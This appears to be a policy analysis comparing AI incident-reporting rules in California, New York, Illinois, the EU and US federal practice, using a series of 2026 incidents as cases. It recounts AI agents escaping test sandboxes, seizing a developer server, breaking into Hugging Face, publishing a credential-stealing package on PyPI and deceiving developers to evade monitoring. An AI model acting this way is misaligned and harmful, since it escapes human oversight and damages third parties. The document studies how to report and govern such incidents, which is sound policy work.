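| Event | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 in July 2025, with the agreed amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights | Report if this demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Report | No report |
| A model escapes control and damages property | Report if this demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Report | No report unless the damage exceeds $1 billion |
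| A model deceives its developer to evade monitoring | Report if this demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Report, except in a test designed to elicit it | The same, but only if it also demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model first reaches its developer's own danger threshold | No specific trigger | Report | No report |

The July version would very probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines and lost private data and code, and the bill counted intangible property as property. OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control in the legal sense, or that copying a file does not damage it. It would then have had to explain why falsified records were not deception, without relying on the catastrophic-risk condition.

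Wiener's amendments of 5 September removed most of this. In a second analysis, for a hearing six days later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". One of the changes it listed limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually result in harm. Others cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped the independent audits and replaced the public disclosure of internal-use risk assessments with confidential summaries.

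The opposition came from business groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless Wiener amended it. In July the Chamber of Commerce and its allies had called the definition of a critical safety incident vague and asked Wiener to "eliminate vague triggers". They also thought it unworkable to make developers report incidents involving models that other companies had modified. The Chamber of Progress worried that companies could be investigated for what a model might enable rather than what it had done.

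These letters explain the pressure on Wiener, but the passages in the committee's analyses contain no request to limit reporting to deaths and injuries. The groups mainly complained about vagueness. Requiring bodily injury fixes that, because a company can usually tell whether someone has been hurt, but Wiener could have made the triggers clearer in other ways. The July trigger for unauthorised access to weights was already quite precise, yet the September amendments added an injury requirement to it. They also made the deception category vaguer, because "materially increased catastrophic risk" is harder to judge than anything they removed.

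Anthropic endorsed the September version of SB 53 in a letter to the committee and praised it for relying on disclosure instead of the technical mandates in SB 1047. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have called for a stronger SB 53 since the breach.

### How New York came to match it

New York's Legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), a reportable "safety incident" was either a known case of critical harm or an incident that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Like SB 1047, this covered events that had hurt nobody if they revealed enough danger. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times those in the final law.

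Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the condition that it be changed, and the amendment she negotiated with the Legislature became law in March 2026, according to *The new frontier*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The amendment repealed the first version and replaced the definition of a safety incident with California's four categories, but kept New York's 72-hour deadline.

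The case for matching California was mostly about consistency. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes concerns that developers operating nationwide would face different rules in different states. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, consider the convergence of the two laws more important than their remaining differences. A shared definition makes compliance simpler, but it also meant that the concessions Wiener had made to business groups in California now applied in New York, whose Legislature had voted for a lower threshold.

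Illinois then adopted the same definition in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

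## What the European Union and the US federal government ask for

OpenAI had a good argument that no American state required it to report the Hugging Face breach. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reports that it nevertheless notified the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most powerful AI models. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but lawyers disagree about whether the breach was one. The White House has demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately, but Congress has passed no general law requiring them to.

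### The four harms in the EU definition

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its result. Under Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly" leads to any one of these harms:

- someone's death or a serious injury to their health;
- a disruption to the running of critical infrastructure, such as a water supply, that is both serious and irreversible;
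- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

All four are events that have already happened, so an attack that failed because a hospital had just updated its software would not be a serious incident, even if it targeted the system that dispenses drugs. The infrastructure category is also narrow, because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. A power cut that engineers repair within an hour might not qualify.

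The third harm is the most likely to cover low-harm incidents because it requires neither injury nor financial loss and does not include the word "serious". Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so an agent that copies people's medical files could infringe that right without hurting anyone. But the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 would make only large-scale interference with fundamental rights reportable, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). Under that standard, a model's theft of 300 patients' phone numbers would probably not be reportable.

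The EU threshold for property damage is lower than that of the American states, which require more than $1 billion in damage. The EU also covers violations of rights, which the state definition leaves out. But it has no counterpart to the states' deception category, which is the only state category that can cover a low-harm incident.

### One duty in force and one postponed

Two duties use this definition. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the most powerful ones. These providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. They must also report to national authorities where appropriate. Article 55 sets no deadline in days.

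The AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum for a company with €10 billion in turnover would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

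Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety component of a medical device. Their providers must report to national market surveillance authorities. A provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must investigate the incident, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

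This second duty has little practical effect yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, some to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment did not delay the AI Office's new powers over general-purpose models.

The draft guidance that A&O Shearman describes was written for Article 73. The Commission consulted on it from 26 September to 7 November 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). Because both duties share a definition, the Commission's reading of "serious" for a recruitment tool could influence its reading for a frontier model. The draft's approach would fit incidents like those of 2026 poorly. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* objects that the draft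 concentrates on a single agent failing once, with one cause and one effect. In the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, hundreds of agents acted together over several days.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The deadlines for general-purpose models come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document in which companies commit to particular ways of meeting their duties under the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The table shows how long a company has to send its first report under the Code and under Article 73.

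| What the incident led to | Code of Practice | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days, and the same for a "widespread infringement" |
| Cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate category |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Any of the other harms | 15 days | 15 days |

According to act legal, companies that have signed the Code must then update the AI Office every four weeks. If the five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach had started on 20 July, when OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were responsible, the first report would have been due on 25 July.

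The cybersecurity category matters most for low-harm incidents because it has no equivalent among the Act's four harms. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, a developer would not have to report the theft to California, but a company that had signed the Code would have to report it as a cybersecurity breach within five days.

The Code also covers near misses, which the Act never mentions. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, found three such provisions. Companies must use information about near misses when they identify systemic risks. If serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable, companies must reassess their whole safety framework and may have to update a model's safety report. A company therefore has to keep track of near misses but does not have to report each one. The AI Office may still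 learn of some from the safety reports that companies send it.

Hennis also notes that watching public forums for signs of a model's use is one of the methods the Code suggests for monitoring it after release. Someone doing this for OpenAI might have found the agents' posts on the German wiki before outside researchers did. However, the Code does not require forum monitoring.

Companies have a commercial incentive to interpret the threshold narrowly. To weaken this incentive, the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission repeats this in connection with its published template for Article 55 reports. The statement may reassure a company's lawyers, but it does not guarantee that the AI Office will disregard the contents of a report.

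### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

The legal scholars Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. In *AI Goes Off Script*, however, Fischer and Presta (2026) think the breach arguably fell outside the definition because it caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no infringement of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property.

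The last two are open to dispute. Hugging Face lost private code and had to rebuild compromised machines, but the Act sets no threshold for serious property damage. Whether anyone's rights were at stake depends on what private data the agents copied. Data protection law would apply if the data included personal information about people in Europe, but not if they copied only source code.

The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models also treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Under them this incident would clearly count, because the agents broke into another company's systems and stole its credentials. But the guidelines are not binding, as Fischer and Presta point out, and a court might decide that the Commission had added a fifth harm to a list of four. OpenAI was in a weaker position than most to make that objection, because it had signed a code that sets a deadline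 for reporting this kind of event.

Small changes to the facts could therefore put a very similar attack outside the duty. Suppose a developer that has not signed the Code loses control of its agents during a test. The agents break into a firm, read its source code for a week and leave without damaging a machine or touching personal data. The developer would have lost control as completely as OpenAI did, but it could plausibly argue that none of the four harms had occurred.

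### Models that are still in testing

There is also a dispute about whether the Act applies to models in testing, because it exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not cover testing, and that it is a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes (summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market. He sees no consensus on how it applies before then.

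The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that providers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. An unnamed official told Euronews, more narrowly, that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official considered that condition met because the incident affected Hugging Face, which operates globally. The incident also affected customers in the EU.

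On the official's reasoning, whether the AI Office can act depends on where the victim does business. A break-in at a company with no European customers might never come under the Act, however dangerous the model. This is an odd basis for a safety rule, because the agents did not choose Hugging Face for its European customers, and a developer cannot predict whom its escaped agents will attack.

Scannell's objection also fits OpenAI's unreleased prototype better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a commercial product and so is harder to describe as still in development. Most of the agents were copies of the prototype, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

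### What OpenAI reported and what it left out

OpenAI did not report everything its agents had done. In September, independent researchers revealed that in May some of them had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident but had received no formal report.

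Soares says the Act required that report, but the evidence does not establish this. Even by the researchers' account, an attempted attack that harmed nobody would be a near miss, which the definition excludes. Euractiv was more cautious, noting that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier discussed the wiki and said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Hennis understood this to mean a report about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier may have meant the report on Hugging Face. If Euractiv is right, OpenAI reported only the most serious of the three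 incidents, which would suggest, as Euractiv observes, that the company interprets the reporting duty fairly narrowly.

The AI Office also wanted more information than a report gave it. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The office asked, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

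By November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected (request summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Members of the Commission's scientific panel had already warned that many incidents might be going unreported. A regulator that requires reports only of serious harm can count less serious incidents only by asking about them. Unlike the members of Congress who wrote to the same companies, the AI Office can back its questions with enforcement powers.

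The European rules also leave the investigation largely to the developer. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the rules do not require an independent, external investigation after an incident. METR investigated the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI invited it to.

### What existing US federal law requires

The United States has no federal statute specifically for developers of highly capable models. In a Reuters explainer from 16 September, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad legal requirement to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Several general laws could still apply to particular incidents.

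The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, requires a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Whether an incident must be disclosed depends on its effect on the company's finances. In the summer of 2026, Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during a test run by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta write that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. An intrusion like that could be alarming and still make no difference to investors in a company of Google's size. Anthropic, which filed in October to sell shares to the public, will come under the same rule once it is listed.

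All 50 states have data breach laws that require companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal information are exposed. Federal statutes add similar duties in industries such as health care and finance. Whether these laws apply depends on whose data leaked, and they contain little about how a model behaved. They may also put the duty to notify on the company that was breached. Hugging Face, for example, could tell its users about a breach in July, but it did not know whose agents had caused it.

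The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products or hides known dangers. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the agency demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Like the AI Office's requests, these demands came after the incidents were public.

The main federal hacking law punishes break-ins but does not require anyone to report them. Prosecutors would also have difficulty using it when an AI system acts by itself, because it applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta argue that no party is clearly responsible in such cases. Merken and Scarcella suggest that the Justice Department could argue that the developer recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct.

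### The White House demand and the federal practices

In October, after Anthropic disclosed the false visa applications, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force demanded that developers disclose any incidents with their models at once and quickly remedy any harm they caused, according to Hoefer. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to work out how developers should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

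The White House demand uses the word "must", but Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November, more than seven weeks later, that no federal law clearly required companies to report such escapes. A company that kept quiet would therefore be defying the White House without clearly breaking a reporting law. A developer may comply anyway, because it wants government contracts or fears worse regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had already signed a White House accord in September that commits them to controls and audits.

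A day after Michael's appointment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and evaluate advanced agents. The document defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the controls its operator has set to limit its task or preserve human oversight. The definition applies even if no one outside the developer is affected.

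It also covers near misses, which it defines as events that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. It leaves out cases caused mainly by an outsider, for example someone who hides malicious instructions in a web page that the agent reads. Companies can share information about both incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

Under the practices, companies should not only report an incident but also preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamp with, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, and then strengthen their controls before restarting the system. In July, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests three days after it found that agents had taken over one of its servers. The takeover would probably have counted as a control incident in its own right under these practices, so OpenAI would have been expected to complete a root-cause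 analysis before resuming the tests.

The table applies the different rules to four events.

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to get past its controls and fails | No report, unless it deceived the developer in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk | The company tracks it as a near miss but does not report it | Near miss, voluntary report |
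| Agents take over one of the developer's own servers | The same | Unclear, possibly a cybersecurity breach under the Code | Control incident, voluntary report |
| Agents steal another company's code | The same | Report under the Code, disputed under the Act | Control incident, voluntary report |
| An escaped agent causes a death | Report | Report | Control incident, voluntary report |

The federal definition covers the most events but has the least legal force. It weakens one objection to reporting low-harm incidents, that nobody can define them without reference to harm, because three federal agencies have done so. Companies will still disagree about which uninstructed actions are "significant".

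### Federal bills and the state laws

Several proposals are before Congress. One bill would require developers to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor described it to Reuters as a way to catch problems early. Another proposal would let the Secretary of Commerce seek evidence that companies are taking reasonable precautions.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, could reduce incident reporting. It would create a federal framework for AI and, for three years after enactment, override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

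The draft's effect on the states' reporting duties would depend on what counts as regulating development. A duty to report an incident during training or testing looks like a rule about development, so the draft could well displace it. A duty to report harm from a model that customers are already using is easier to defend as a rule about products. The states use a single definition for both situations, so a court might have to separate them. Most of the 2026 incidents came from testing and internal use, where the state duties would be most likely to be displaced. Unless the federal framework included its own reporting duty, developers could have to send American officials fewer reports than they do now.

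The draft's prospects are uncertain. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, two days after New York's reporting duty takes effect.

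## The argument for reporting before serious harm

The state laws probably covered none of the known incidents of 2026, and European law covered at most some of them. People who want a lower threshold usually start from the more general problem of how to regulate a technology before anyone is sure how dangerous it is.

### The evidence dilemma

A legislature that acts early on AI may write rules against dangers that never appear and miss the ones that do. If it waits, its evidence may come from a disaster. An international group of 96 experts called this the "evidence dilemma" in a scientific report on AI safety. Members of the group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 took up the idea in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

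The dilemma is worst for dangers such as loss of control and AI-assisted hacking. In 2025 the evidence on both was partial, and experts interpreted it very differently. Some expected large-scale harm within months, while others thought it was decades away.

Incident reporting seems to offer a way out of the dilemma because it produces evidence without forbidding anything. Developers can keep building what they like, and have the work of reporting only when something has gone wrong. Officials learn which dangers are real, and can then write rules for those or decide that they need none. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to ease the dilemma this way. It adds that some once-hypothetical risks had been documented by the time it was published in November, since models had exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission.

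Neither report settles how low the threshold should be. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it later, and they were thinking mainly of models already in public use. The case for making developers report low-harm incidents needs a longer argument, with five premises:

1. Developers know far more than governments about what their models do, and the gap is growing because companies use their strongest models internally first.
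2. Companies will not share enough of this knowledge unless the law makes them.
3. Incidents without serious harm carry information about serious harm to come.
4. Governments can use that information in time.
5. A report that is due only after a disaster tells the government little that it would not learn anyway.

If any of premises 1 to 4 is false, a new duty is hard to justify. Premise 5 is meant to rule out the less burdensome option of leaving the thresholds where they are.

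### Premise 1: developers know more than governments

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an information gap between the AI industry and government. According to the paper, one result was that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

Arnold and Llerena expect the deficit to grow, because the best internal models may pull further ahead of the best public ones as AI speeds up the companies' own research. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI said that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI had paused some internal work on the model, Fortune reported, and the public learned all this because the company chose to announce it.

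Governments get some information about what happens inside AI companies from the risk summaries that developers send to Cal OES, the documents that the AI Office can demand and the UK AI Security Institute's own tests. But a risk assessment describes what a company thinks a model might do, and a test shows what the model did under the tester's conditions, so officials would not learn from either that agents had taken over a server at the company the week before.

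Developers often don't know either, which is more damaging to the premise. Anthropic found its models' break-ins months late, and only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to look. A duty to report known incidents might even discourage companies from searching, since they wouldn't have to report incidents they hadn't found. Bommasani and colleagues argue that reports will be accurate only if companies are equipped to monitor for the events they have to report. OpenAI seems to agree, since it has asked California to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to The Next Web.

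So the premise holds in a weaker form. Developers may not know what their models have done, but they hold nearly all the records needed to find out. Victims are a less reliable source of this information. Anthropic at first reached two of the three organisations in its July disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A reporting duty would work much better if developers also had a monitoring duty.

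### Premise 2: companies will not share enough unprompted

OpenAI's conduct in July looks like a counterexample. It disclosed the Hugging Face breach without a clear legal duty, then gave outside investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which METR called an excellent precedent.

Nobody had asked OpenAI to disclose, but it was under some pressure. Hugging Face had already gone public, as KQED reported, and someone else might have traced the agents back to OpenAI. Other incidents came out more slowly. OpenAI acknowledged the German wiki episode only after journalists had found out about it, and Google did the same with Gemini's break-ins.

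Anthropic is a better example of voluntary candour. It published its account six days after finding the incidents, although no victim had complained, and urged other developers to search their own records. But companies differ widely in what they disclose about their procedures. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, compared what developers said about handling serious incidents. OpenAI described formal plans with escalation thresholds and staff on call. The institute found no information about a reporting framework at Google DeepMind, though the company may have had one.

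Arnold and Llerena argue that a voluntary system also puts candid companies at a disadvantage, because they attract more scrutiny than silent ones. The events of 2026 fit this fairly well. American and European officials directed most of their questions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed the most. But part of that scrutiny was about what the two companies had left out, and Anthropic still disclosed more incidents later.

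Disclosure can also benefit a company. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider, cited by The Next Web, offered a cynical reading of OpenAI's announcements, in which the company gets to tell the world that its unreleased models are frighteningly good at hacking and then takes credit for slowing them down. The disadvantage of disclosing is probably greatest for dull, embarrassing incidents, such as a badly configured test, which bring attention but no prestige. If every developer had to report those, filing a report would no longer single a company out.

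A mandate would not guarantee that incidents are reported. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with other reporting mandates, such as those for vaccine reactions. They expect reporting to work best where companies and regulators both want to reduce the risk, or where the law protects those who report.

### The rival position: voluntary reports for the rest

Many people who accept that governments need more information would still require reports only of serious harm and rely on voluntary reports for everything else.

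The most detailed design for the voluntary part is Robusto's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It proposes a national hub at NIST where developers, employees, researchers and people harmed by AI could report both incidents and hazards. A company could therefore report a dangerous ability before the model had used it. The form would require as little information as possible but let people add as much as they wanted. Reporters could choose to reveal their names only to the hub's staff, and employees would have legal protection against retaliation.

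The design has two advantages. NIST is not a regulator and cannot fine anyone, so a company's lawyers have less reason to object to a candid report. A voluntary system also needs no precise trigger. Under a mandatory one, somebody has to decide whether a strange event was legally a near miss, and a wrong answer may lead to a penalty, whereas the hub would take the report either way. Wei and Heim found that near-miss systems in other industries tend to be voluntary, and that writers on the subject agree that reporting one's own near misses should not lead to punishment.

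Frontier developers might not use a system for sharing incident reports. There are only a few of them, they compete fiercely, and Wei and Heim note that they have been reluctant to share technical information about their models. As an incentive, Kolt and colleagues suggest letting developers see others' reports only if they report too. This might attract a company eager to learn from its rivals' mistakes, but it would appeal less to a market leader that thinks it has little to learn, or to any company whose own incident was worse than its rivals'.

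Even if a hub were well used, its staff would have trouble telling whether a developer that filed nothing for a year had no incidents or had ten and didn't report them. A mandatory system doesn't remove this ambiguity, but it makes withholding a reportable incident illegal. CSET found that voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. This is one reason its own proposal includes a mandatory part.

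CSET's proposal doesn't say where the mandatory threshold should be, though it is often taken as support for a high one. It would require companies to report "covered incidents" and leaves the types of incident to later research. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend a hybrid of mandatory and voluntary reporting, and in their example developers must report and users may choose to. A country could adopt either design and still require developers to report every escape from a sandbox.

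The events of 2026 are only weak evidence against voluntary reporting, because for most of the year American developers had to choose between disclosing an incident publicly and telling nobody. A confidential hub would have given them an easier option, and the three federal agencies that published voluntary practices in October now offer something close to one. If developers use that channel for embarrassing incidents as well as impressive ones, the case for mandatory reporting will be weaker.

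A voluntary channel seems well suited to hazards, minor near misses and reports from people outside the companies. It is much less convincing for incidents such as the takeover of OpenAI's server in early July, because the only people who could report it had the most reason not to.

### Premise 3: low-harm incidents are warnings

An incident is a useful warning if its cause could lead to something worse next time. That depends on whether the incident revealed a new capability, a failed safeguard or only bad luck.

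In April 2026 Anthropic instructed a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to try to escape from a sandbox. The model built a "moderately sophisticated" exploit, reached the internet, contacted the researcher in charge and published details of what it had done, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). The escape caused no reported harm, and the model was following instructions. But a model that can escape when told to may also escape without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did three months later. Evidence of a new capability is especially informative because the capability persists and rival companies' models are likely to acquire it soon.

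A report of a failed safeguard is useful as long as nobody has repaired the safeguard. In Anthropic's first three disclosed break-ins, the models all got online through the same contractor's test environment. Anyone who had caught the first break-in could have closed the connection before the later ones. This lesson may apply only to one company, although a contractor can make the same mistake for several clients.

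There is much less to learn from bad luck. One of the fictional targets in those tests happened to share its name with a real company, a coincidence that is unlikely to recur. But the coincidence would have done no harm if the test environment had been sealed. Most real incidents also combine bad luck with a fixable fault, and a short first report may not be enough to separate the two.

Luck can also keep the harm small. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry where programmers download Python software. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's automatic checks removed it. In that time, 15 systems ran it, and the model stole credentials from one of them, a malware scanner at a security company. The model had no prior information about the company. A more popular package could have done far more damage, even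 if the model's abilities and its developer's precautions had been the same. A threshold based on actual harm would therefore make reporting depend partly on luck.

Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. A serious objection to treating small incidents as signs of large ones is that minor failures may have different causes from catastrophes. If a model submits a visa form on the wrong website, officials learn little about whether another model could help someone build a biological weapon. A company might also reduce its number of minor incidents and wrongly conclude that it had become safer.

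The premise is therefore true of some low-harm incidents and false of others. It is most plausible where the same ability and the same missing safeguard could have produced a much worse result against a different target. The Hugging Face breach is one such case. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the breach had surprised her and called it "a major warning shot". Her surprise matters because her job is to study what AI agents might do, and a report that only confirms what specialists already expect adds less.

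### How organisations misread near misses

There is reason to doubt that a company will learn from its own near misses, even though it could do so without telling anyone. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. Managers judge a near miss by its outcome, count it as a success and feel safer afterwards, even though chance helped avert the failure. They then perceive less risk than a statistician would calculate.

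*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that a near miss with a hazard such as a hurricane or an oil spill can make people's later decisions more or less risky, depending largely on how they interpret the event. Staff who find that AI agents have seized a server might conclude that their response worked, or that the next group of agents could get further.

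OpenAI's decisions to keep testing after the warnings of June and early July seem to fit the first reading. But the published record doesn't show what the staff were thinking, and some of the company's leaders may not have misread the warnings, because they never received them.

This research strengthens the case for sending reports outside the company, because an official has no project to defend and can compare incidents at several developers. But a long run of reports in which nobody was hurt could make officials complacent too. The safeguard is to ask what would have happened with worse luck, and a form that covers only the outcome will not prompt anyone to do that.

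### Premise 4: governments can use the information in time

The dates from 2026 give a rough test of early reporting. Some of OpenAI's agents had got onto the internet by 26 May, and a team noticed at around that time. If California had required developers to report any such escape within its usual 15 days, the report would have been due about 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face began. A report on the server takeover of 4 July would have been due on 19 July, after the attack was over. Under New York's 72-hour limit, it would have been due on 7 July, the day OpenAI restarted its tests.

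A report can therefore help prevent the next incident, but it can seldom stop the one it describes. In June, an official in California could have asked OpenAI what it had done about the open route, but could not have ordered it to stop testing. Cal OES could have passed the report to federal officials. Arnold and Llerena warn that if the information stays in a state agency with little authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets few of the benefits.

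Kolt and colleagues argue that to use reports, a government body must be able to keep sensitive information secure, understand it technically and act on it. They say it needs the staff and legal powers to do so, and enough independence to act impartially. They expect governments to need considerable time and talent to build this capacity. They also suggest sending different reports to different bodies, such as reports about hacking to a cybersecurity agency and reports about pathogens to a biosecurity agency.

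Governments can move quickly when they are worried enough. Security concerns about advanced models had already prompted White House interventions before Anthropic's disclosure in July (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Warning other developers is a less dramatic use of reports, but it may be more reliable. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and found three break-ins the next. An official who had received a report in June could have sent every developer a short warning without naming OpenAI, which might have prompted the same search a month earlier.

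But Anthropic was reacting to a public disclosure, and a confidential report that an agency keeps to itself would have had no such effect. Even public warnings don't always work. The Mythos Preview escape was public in April, and OpenAI's sandbox still failed in July. For premise 4 to hold, someone must also have the authority and inclination to act on the information, and this is the weakest part of the argument in the American states.

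### Premise 5: reports of disasters come too late to add much

Arnold and Llerena argue that a law limited to mass casualties and enormous losses gives officials no new information. If an AI system kills 50 people, the governor will find out without a mandatory report. In Britain, Shaffer Shane makes a similar argument in *AI incident reporting*, a paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. He wants the government to learn about new kinds of harm through a proper reporting process rather than from the news.

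The premise is too strong. People may know that a disaster has happened without knowing that AI caused it, or whose AI it was. After a large power cut, engineers might spend weeks looking for a fault in the grid while a developer had logs showing the cause. A duty to report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are still at risk, would be very valuable in such a case. The states' loss-of-control category also covers a single injury, which might never reach the news.

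Disaster reports are useful for finding the cause and organising the response, but they do little for prevention. They are also rare, and an office that receives no reports for three years gets no practice in reading them. When the first one arrives, its staff will have to make sense of it during an emergency, with no earlier incidents for comparison.

### Whether reports lead to premature rules

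A vivid report can lead to a bad early rule, even though supporters offer reporting as a way to avoid such rules. Legislators may write a law around the latest incident and find that it doesn't fit the next. OpenAI's proposal to California could have this problem. The company wants developers to monitor for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. This describes the Hugging Face breach almost exactly, but it might not cover the edits to the German wiki, the false visa applications or the false murder tip.

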